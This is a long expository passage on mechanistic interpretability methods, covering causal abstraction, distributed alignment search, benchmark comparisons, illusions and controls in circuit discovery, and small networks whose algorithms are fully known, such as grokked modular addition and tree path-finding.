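Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm, whereas all the methods so far start from the network and look for something interpretable in it. Researchers write down a procedure that would solve the task and name each intermediate quantity, which is called a causal variable. They match one of these variables to a place in the network and make the same change to both. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the network and the algorithm should then give the same answer.

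Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced a task that suits this method well. The model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. One algorithm for it has two intermediate variables:

P = (price > lower bound)
Q = (price < upper bound)
answer = "yes" if P and Q are both true, otherwise "no"

Suppose the base input is "Is 5 between 2 and 8?" P and Q are both true, so the answer is yes. The source input is "Is 5 between 6 and 9?" P is false and Q is true, so the answer is no. In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on the base input but give P its value from the source input. P is then false while Q is still true, so the answer changes from yes to no.

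The researchers then repeat the swap in the network. They run the model on the source, store the part of its internal state that they think holds P, and insert it at the same place when they run the model on the base. If the model now answers "no", its answer matches the algorithm's.

One agreement is weak evidence, because other explanations predict it too. The stored part might hold the final answer, which was "no" on the source, or it might hold both bounds. A second pair can rule these out, with "Is 5 between 6 and 9?" as the base and "Is 5 between 1 and 4?" as the source. Both answers are "no", but P is true on the source and Q is true on the base, so swapping in the source's P should produce a "yes" that neither input gives by itself.

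| What the swap copies from the source | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | no |
| P, above the lower bound | no | yes |
| Q, below the upper bound | yes | no |
| Mid-point of the interval | yes | no |
| Both bounds | no | no |
| Final answer | no | no |

Only a place that holds P should give "no" on the first pair and "yes" on the second. If the model's answers keep matching the algorithm's predictions over thousands of such pairs, the model computes something equivalent to P from many different inputs, and its later layers use the result as the algorithm does. A model that had memorised separate answers to familiar questions would not be expected to contain a part that can be moved between questions in this way.

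Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the model may use another algorithm, or it may use this one but store P elsewhere or in a form that the swap doesn't capture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when a search finds no match, the cause may well be the search itself.

### Distributed alignment search

The vector at one token of Llama-3-8B or Alpaca has 4,096 numbers, and P need not occupy any one of them. It may lie along a direction that involves all 4,096, mixed with information that the swap should leave alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. If r_base and r_src are the vectors from the two runs, the new vector is

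r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

Here, Q is a matrix (not the upper-bound check) whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along those rows, so the new vector matches the source along them and the base in all directions perpendicular to them.

For example, in two dimensions, let Q be the single direction (0.6, 0.8), r_base = (2, 1) and r_src = (3, −6). The component of r_base along Q is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the component of r_src is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 6 = −3. The swap changes the base's component from 2 to −3 by subtracting five times Q, which gives (2, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1, −3). The component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1.

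To find Q, researchers draw many pairs of inputs and use the algorithm to calculate the right answer after each swap. They then minimise

loss(Q) = average over pairs of −y_cf · log(y_new)

where y_cf is 1 for the answer that the algorithm predicts and 0 for all others, and y_new contains the model's probabilities after the swap. If the algorithm predicts "no" and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about 0.1 to the average. At a probability of 0.2 it adds about 1.6. Only Q changes during training, while the model's weights stay the same.

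The final score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = average over pairs of [model's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Researchers should compute the score on pairs they did not use to find Q. A high score supports the algorithm only for inputs like those they tested.

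Wu and colleagues applied an extended version of DAS, which also learns how many directions to swap, to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They compared four algorithms. One checks only the lower bound as a separate step, another checks both bounds, a third measures how far the price is from the middle of the interval, and the last handles the interval as a unit. All four solve the task perfectly, so they could not be distinguished by testing answers, but they could be by swapping. For both algorithms that check bounds, IIA reached or exceeded 0.85, which is Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. For the other two, it peaked at about 0.72.

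A score of 0.72 is only about 0.12 higher than those two algorithms scored with randomly chosen directions. This random baseline was about 0.60 for them and about 0.50 for the algorithms that check bounds. For many swaps, the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same, so swapping a part of the model that has no effect on the answer still matches some predictions. An IIA score therefore means little without a random baseline.

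The result is also limited to gaps of $2.50 to $7.50 between the bounds, a range Wu and colleagues chose because Alpaca made errors outside it. Comparing a price with each bound would work for any gap, so the algorithm they found describes Alpaca on the questions it handles well but doesn't explain its failures. Within that range, they report that the match between the algorithm and the model held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

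Huang and colleagues studied the same task in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 96% of their questions right. They trained DAS on 10,000 pairs drawn from 1,024 questions the model had answered correctly. The lower-bound check worked best in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-dollar part of the price. They also saw signs of a shortcut, in which the model answers "no" as soon as the lower-bound check fails. This shortcut isn't brittle, because a price below the lower bound is outside the interval whatever the upper bound is. Huang and colleagues later used such variables to predict which answers would be wrong.

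### How the methods compare

Researchers used to test new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which made results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, provides fixed tasks, input pairs and scores. It has one track for circuits and one for causal variables, and uses four open models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 8B.

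The circuit track measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The score is the average distance from a perfect faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. Randomly chosen edges score about 0.7. Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall, scoring 0.00 for Llama-3.1 on two-digit arithmetic and 0.01 on the sentence about Mary and John. On the harder set of school science questions, the best score for any method was 0.18.

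The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method scores the circuit's true edges above the others. Averaged gradients had an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exact patching of every edge had an AUC of 0.28, worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict well what happens when many change together.

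In the causal variable track, they compared DAS with simpler methods that swap selected neurons, selected sparse autoencoder features, or the whole vector. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Causal variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
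| Position of the right option, easier science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had an advantage because it is the only method that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its directions. The poor performance of autoencoder features is more surprising, because they are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together. This result is evidence against using them to find a variable that researchers can already name, but it is weaker evidence about their usefulness for exploring a model when nobody yet knows what to look for.

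The carry result bears most directly on robust reasoning. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so swapping in the source's carry value should make a model that adds in columns answer 32 instead of 42. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of its additions right, but even at the best layer it gave the predicted answer after only 65% of swaps. Gemma-2, a smaller model, did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

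Researchers tried to improve on these scores in a follow-up competition, described by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered circuit methods. Combining the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, but neither approach was best on every measure. One team entered the other track with non-linear versions of DAS, which raised the best-layer score for the country of a city from 64% to 79%. The score for the carry, where the team tried only one version, stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find variables that the model doesn't have, so the gains need further checks.

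### The distance to olympiad problems

All of these tests are far simpler than an olympiad problem. The hardest questions in the benchmark are multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, with single-letter answers. A model working on the triangle problem may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its intermediate results may be in the text, in the vectors or in both. In the causal variable track, Mueller and colleagues also drop every example that the model gets wrong, which removes the cases where a brittle strategy would show. Outside researchers can't apply any of these methods to GPT-5.2, because its weights are not public.

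The triangle problem shows how such a test could distinguish two methods that both give the correct answer. With sides of 108, 126 and 39, the full procedure and the tangent shortcut both give 751, but only the full procedure computes CB′, the distance from C to the circle's second crossing of line BC. If researchers replaced the model's value for CB′ with 720/7, its value in the triangle with sides 100, 120 and 40, a model using the full procedure would get BE = 4,212/287 and answer 4,499, while a model using the shortcut would still answer 751.

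To run it, researchers would have to find where the model represents CB′ among thousands of tokens. DAS would need many pairs of triangles that the model solves correctly. The researchers would also have to test the algorithm the model actually uses, and a geometry problem can have several valid solutions. Wu and colleagues could list four candidate algorithms in advance for the price-tag task, but nobody has a comparable list for most olympiad problems.

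## Checking that a located mechanism is the one the model uses

Suppose researchers ran the triangle test, swapped in the new value for CB′, and the model answered 4,499 as predicted. That would be good but not conclusive evidence that it uses the full procedure. A swap can produce the predicted answer by a route the model never normally takes. Several algorithms may predict the same answer, or the search that located CB′ may have done part of the computation itself. Researchers have demonstrated all three problems, mostly in networks small enough to check.

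### A patch that wakes an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example that one can work through by hand. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

so y always equals x. Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The value h₁ also equals x, but the output ignores it. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so the researchers call it dormant.

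With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, we can patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes h₃. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and they differ by 4/√2 along this direction. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would see the same output if the direction carried x. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along the combined direction changes the output because h₁ differs between the inputs and the patch adds half of that difference to h₂.

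The same thing can happen in a real language model. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small uses information about which of the two names came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that holds this information in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They measured by what fraction each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one.

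| What they patched | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, just as the toy patch depended on h₁. The residual stream direction passed the corresponding check. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the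 MLP's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how a network distributes information. They also point out that h₃ itself fails the check in the toy network. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But that figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their point, but it removes the failure they cite. The rescaled check also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, so this toy network can't show whether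 the check works.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. They think a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers shows that nothing has been found, whereas they had reported about 85% for Alpaca on the price-tag task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that removes half of the lead still matters. The two groups also disagree about an experiment on facts, in which a patch makes a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so, as the reply notes, the direction may mean no more than "return the source's answer".

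The groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name search, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both sets of results support searching the residual stream, which every later layer has to read from, and distrusting small effects inside an MLP. The result with random weights is the hardest to reconcile with the reply, because a random matrix can't be part of a mechanism the model learned.

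### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one mechanism may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was so small that they could run every possible circuit in it on its own and search widely for ways to interpret each one.

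One study found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. The study also tested only two candidate algorithms by causal abstraction and found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but didn't remove the ambiguity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

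The networks and tasks here are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, though they think somebody would have to show why. They consider choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this criterion didn't identify a single one. A pragmatic reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the model.

For robustness, I think the pragmatic reply is half right. Every correct formula for XOR gives the same answer on all four possible inputs, so picking the wrong formula would never lead to a wrong prediction. But for addition, the lookup table and the carry procedure give different answers on longer sums. Ambiguity matters when the surviving explanations predict different answers to new questions, and the remedy is then to test the model on those questions.

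### When the search supplies the algorithm

DAS finds what to swap with a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Any reversible function φ will do:

r_new = φ⁻¹(φ(r_base), with chosen coordinates taken from φ(r_src))

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that each leaves a different internal state at every layer. At every layer, each possible answer must be reachable from some state. The network must also have enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.

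To see roughly why this is possible, suppose a network adds by looking up whole sums. Its internal state still identifies the two numbers, so a complicated φ can work out the carry from them. After the researchers swap that carry for another, φ can construct whatever state makes the network answer 32 instead of 42, even though φ, not the network, computed the carry.

The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two names, the researchers tested small open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a non-linear φ, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect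 score only once the model was fully trained.

This result has limits. One algorithm, on a simpler task of comparing vectors, stayed near 50% whichever map the researchers tried, probably because their φ was too small. The theorem also proves only that a suitable φ exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the scores above come from held-out test data, so ordinary held-out examples didn't expose the problem.

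Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the trivial matches but may miss mechanisms that store information non-linearly. For the carry in Llama-3.1, a non-linear search might find a variable that DAS missed, or it might create one that isn't in the model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex φ may be, and note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes.

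### A circuit is an estimate

Circuit discovery has a more ordinary weakness, which is sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as the output of a selection procedure:

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

Here Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of component e, averaged over a sample of inputs, and Λ stands for settings such as the threshold for keeping a component. The circuit depends on the sample, the perturbation method and the settings, as well as the model.

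Suppose, as an invented example, that two edges have true average effects of 0.30 and 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs. On 100 inputs, each measured average has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will have the higher measured average about 39% of the time, so a threshold that keeps only one of the two will often keep the wrong one. Ranking the edges correctly 95% of the time would take about 3,400 inputs.

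The choice of measure can change the picture just as much, as the dispute over the MLP direction in GPT-2 shows.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that researchers seldom give uncertainty for circuits. A simple way to estimate it is to draw new samples from the inputs, repeat the whole circuit search on each, and report how often each edge appears. The overlap between these circuits also gives a baseline for comparing variants of a problem. If circuits from two samples of the same variant share only 70% of their edges, 70% overlap between circuits from different variants is no evidence that the model changed its mechanism.

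### Controls

An untrained copy of the network is probably the most useful control for a search like DAS. If the search scores as well on random weights as on the trained model, the score is not evidence of what the model learned. This control would have rejected the eight-layer φ in the Pythia experiments. If the search scores higher on the trained model, training made a difference, but the model may still not have learned the proposed algorithm.

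The corresponding control for a circuit is a set of random circuits of the same size. If none of 999 random circuits reproduces the model's behaviour as well as the proposed one, a circuit picked at random would have at most about a one in a thousand chance of the same result. This test is easy to pass because most small random circuits break every useful path from the question to the answer, so even a mediocre circuit can outperform them all.

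In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use statistical tests to examine how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need. They tested six circuits from the literature. Synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, met these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. It is reassuring that the tests favour the circuits known to be correct, but a circuit that passes may not be the only one that explains the behaviour.

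Held-out inputs help most when they separate features that occurred together in the original data. If large totals and carries always occurred together in the examples, a direction that seems to represent the carry might instead track the size of the total. Changing the names in the problems would not reveal this, but testing the direction on sums such as 17 + 15, which has a carry and a small total, and 52 + 41, which has a large total and no carry, would.

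Limits on the alignment map work best if researchers set them before the search. They can start with single neurons, then try linear directions, and report the score at each level next to an untrained network's score. A match that appears only with a very flexible map deserves much less confidence.

### Testing the claim that a model carries digits

Lee and colleagues combine these checks into three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears on repeated runs and on inputs unlike the original ones. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

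Lee and colleagues illustrate the second standard with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. In a toy training set where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, a neuron that responds to doctors is indistinguishable from one that responds to men. Only the first would show that the model infers gender from the profession. Telling the two apart requires new kinds of sentences. Lee and colleagues cite a similar problem with a real sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which was found in chat data but didn't carry over to ordinary web text. They rate sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility and probes as passing, but don't rate circuits or DAS.

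The claim "this model adds by carrying digits" is too vague to test, because almost any correct answer fits it. A falsifiable version says that a particular part of the residual stream holds the carry from the units column, and that later layers use it to compute every digit to the left. A test of this version could use 147 + 255 = 402 as the base and 621 + 132 = 753 as the source. Only the base has a carry from the units column.

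| What the swapped part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 402 |
| The units carry, used for all later columns | 392 |
| The units carry, used only for the tens digit | 492 |
| The units digit of the answer and the carry | 393 |
| The source's final answer | 753 |

Only 392 supports the claim. An answer of 492 would suggest that the model determines the hundreds digit separately, as a model that looks only one digit ahead might. Researchers should also choose the layers, the type of map and the lowest acceptable score beforehand, since otherwise they can always blame a failure on the search. If they had required 90% with a linear map, Llama-3.1's 65% on two-digit sums would have counted against this version of the claim, though not against every form of carrying.

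To reproduce a positive result, researchers would repeat the search with new pairs and new random starting points, and check that it keeps finding the same part of the model. That part should also work when the question reads "147 plus 255", and when the size of the total no longer correlates with the carry. The same test should fail on an untrained copy of the model.

Prediction is the most demanding standard, because researchers have to use the claim to work out how the model will answer sums that nobody has yet given it. For example, a carry runs through every column in 4,997 + 2,005 = 7,002, but there is no carry in 4,997 + 2,002 = 6,999. A model that carries properly should get both right. A model that looks only one digit ahead chooses the first digit of its answer from the thousands and hundreds columns. Those columns are the same in both sums, so it will choose the same first digit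 for both and get at least one wrong. Researchers can also predict the size of certain errors before they look at the model's answer. If the part that holds the units carry has the wrong value for 38 + 47, the model should answer 75 instead of 85.

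## Small networks whose algorithms are fully known

In a very small network trained on one task, researchers can sometimes read the algorithm from the weights and work out which inputs it can handle. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024. It is hard to settle whether Llama-3.1, for example, adds by carrying digits, because nobody has a full account of what happens inside it.

### Addition by rotation

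In modular addition, totals wrap round, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping at 113. Each number had its own token rather than being written in digits. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of them right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before climbing to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

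The weights showed that the trained network treats numbers as angles. It adds a and b as follows.

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the total:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
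sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output matrix gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right total.

4. The network does this on five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87) for 8 + 6, the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

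With 113 numbers, one circle isn't enough to clearly separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. Whatever k is, some wrong answer lands next to the correct one and scores 0.998. For k = 14, that answer is off by 8. If all five circles count equally, its scores add up to only about 1.4, while the correct answer's scores add up to 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70% (loss is the measure of error that training reduces). They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

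The mechanism is robust across all 12,769 input pairs, most of which were not in the training data. It doesn't extend to larger numbers or other moduli, because the network has no tokens for numbers above 112 and its frequencies work only for arithmetic modulo 113.

### Measuring the circuit before it shows

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. They computed restricted loss using only the part of the output that belongs to the rotation algorithm. They computed excluded loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorization.

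In the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, which means the network was memorising. From there to about pass 9,400, its results on training and test pairs hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was starting to use rotation for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution disappeared. This happened because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling weights towards zero and so favours the solution that needs less weight. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok at all.

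A test at pass 9,000 would therefore have suggested that the network had only memorised, although most of the general circuit was already there. This is probably the clearest case of internal evidence revealing a general mechanism before test scores did. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know what to measure. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of such progress measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when accuracy would jump.

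### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can add perfectly on a circle without using these identities. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition that wraps at 59. They called the rotation method the Clock and found another, which they named the Pizza. It also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line gives the answer. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8 o'clock, directly opposite, so both are on the same line.

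The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the totals are 8 and 10. The scores for candidate c show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite. On the 12-hour clock, it is 0.26 for numbers 5 apart, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin.

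No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With its three main circles it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another, so one circle can handle pairs that another handles poorly.

The complete Clock and Pizza networks both get every sum of the 59 numbers right, but only the Pizza's scores for the possible answers depend on how far apart the two inputs are. On each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Pizza might make more errors than the Clock if noise disturbed the networks' vectors, since it has less margin on some pairs.

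Even for this task, most networks remain unexplained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in the study arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues describe the other solutions only in outline.

### Keeping track of a changing state

If a light is off at first and each press of its switch turns it on or off, it will be on after an odd number of presses. The light is a simple automaton, a system with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. The obvious way to find the final state is to update the state after every input, but a transformer that made one update per layer would need 100 layers for 100 inputs.

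Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that far fewer layers are enough. They define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Every finite-state automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. For the light, one layer is enough, because attention can count the presses and the MLP can compute whether the count is odd. They also trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

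A shortcut in this sense is a correct algorithm, but it becomes brittle when the network learns one of its steps only in part. A standard MLP has no general way to test whether a number is odd, so it has to learn the answer for each count. If half of the inputs are presses on average, a sequence of 100 contains more than 70 presses only about once in 60,000 times, so the network sees very few examples of those counts.

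Accuracy fell on counts that were rare in training, as this explanation predicts, and also on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one input to the next, stayed at 100% on the same tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write down each state and to attend mainly to recent tokens. They interpreted the internals of only a few simple models, so their account of the light rests mostly on the pattern of errors.

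In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals more closely. They trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. Most of their tests used Pythia-160M. The trained models fell into two groups.

Some models combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. Four rearrangements are grouped as (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers can cover 100 steps. Other models first compute parity, which is whether a rearrangement amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. They can get the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements, which takes only a few layers and rules out half of the possible orders. They then find the final order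 among the remaining half by combining pairs.

Probing and patching both distinguished the groups of models. In models that use parity, a linear probe could read it from early layers, while in the others the probe could read it only from the last layer or not at all. The two kinds of test always agreed. Li and colleagues caution, however, that although a model following either algorithm would show that algorithm's signs, the signs don't prove that a model follows it exactly.

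Both groups of models were almost perfect up to roughly the length of the training sequences, then their accuracy dropped steeply. The associative models generally held out longer. In the parity models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the order was already wrong, which shows that the failure is in the step that works out the rest of the order, not in the parity heuristic. With three objects, a wrong order with the right parity has every object in the wrong place, so the mechanism predicts what the mistakes look like as well as when they start.

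Small chance differences in training, sometimes just the order of the examples, determined which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had already been trained on text and the parity one if they had not. The researchers could also steer the outcome, for instance by training a model on parity alone before giving it the full task.

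### Where a network keeps its facts

A network can learn the right rule and still fail because it has stored a fact in the wrong place. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from two of them. In their composition task, "Ada's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's city is Oslo" would imply "the city of Ada's teacher is Oslo". The training data included all 40,000 single facts and many of the conclusions that follow from 95% of them, but no conclusions that used the other 5%.

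The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on unseen conclusions from the 95% had not exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of these conclusions right. It still failed completely on conclusions from the other 5% after 2 million steps.

Patching and the logit lens showed why. The layers up to the fifth use "Ada" and "teacher" to find Ben, and the layers above look up Ben's city. Since the upper layers can't use facts stored in the weights of the lower ones, they need their own copy of the fact about Ben's city. Training creates that copy only for facts that served as the second step of some training example, and the 5% never did. In the failing cases, the fifth layer did contain the equivalent of "Ben" and "city", so the first lookup had worked, but the upper layers lacked the fact needed for the second. Letting layers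 share weights improved the results, which supports this explanation.

The comparison task also needs two facts, such as that Ada is 30 and Ben is 40, to conclude that Ada is younger. But here the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only compare them. Because this requires only one copy of each fact, the network also handled facts that had never been part of a comparison in training. If tested only on familiar facts, both networks would have seemed to apply their rules equally well, even though their circuits were laid out differently.

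Wang and colleagues also explain the slow start by how much the model has to store. The composition task had 7.2 training conclusions for each of the 38,000 facts in the 95%, so memorising all the facts and conclusions takes about 314,000 entries. Storing every fact twice takes at most 80,000, and weight decay favours this smaller solution in the long run. This fits their finding that more conclusions per fact sped up generalisation, while more data at the same ratio did not.

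### A correct procedure that runs out of layers

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied path-finding in trees. They gave a six-layer network a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, together with the root and a goal node, and it had to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

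The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path runs from 1 to 4 to 9 to 12. The first layer stores, with each node, the node above it, and copies the goal, 12, to the position where the answer will appear. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies 9. The third finds the one that ends in 9 and copies 4. Since 4 is directly below the root, 1, it is the next step. The first layer is used for preparation, so a six-layer network can trace back at most five connections.

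To test this, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that level. If the head only records that node, the swap should not affect performance. On paths of up to five connections, the network performed almost as well after the swap.

When the goal is further away, the network combines two other methods. It climbs from several other nodes in parallel, storing the results at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins the pieces. It also raises the scores of nodes directly below the current one that aren't dead ends. This second method is a guess that usually works on these trees, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for other branches. It should fail on deep trees with several long branches. The network's 99.7% accuracy therefore reflects both a correct procedure with a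 depth limit and a heuristic suited to the training data.

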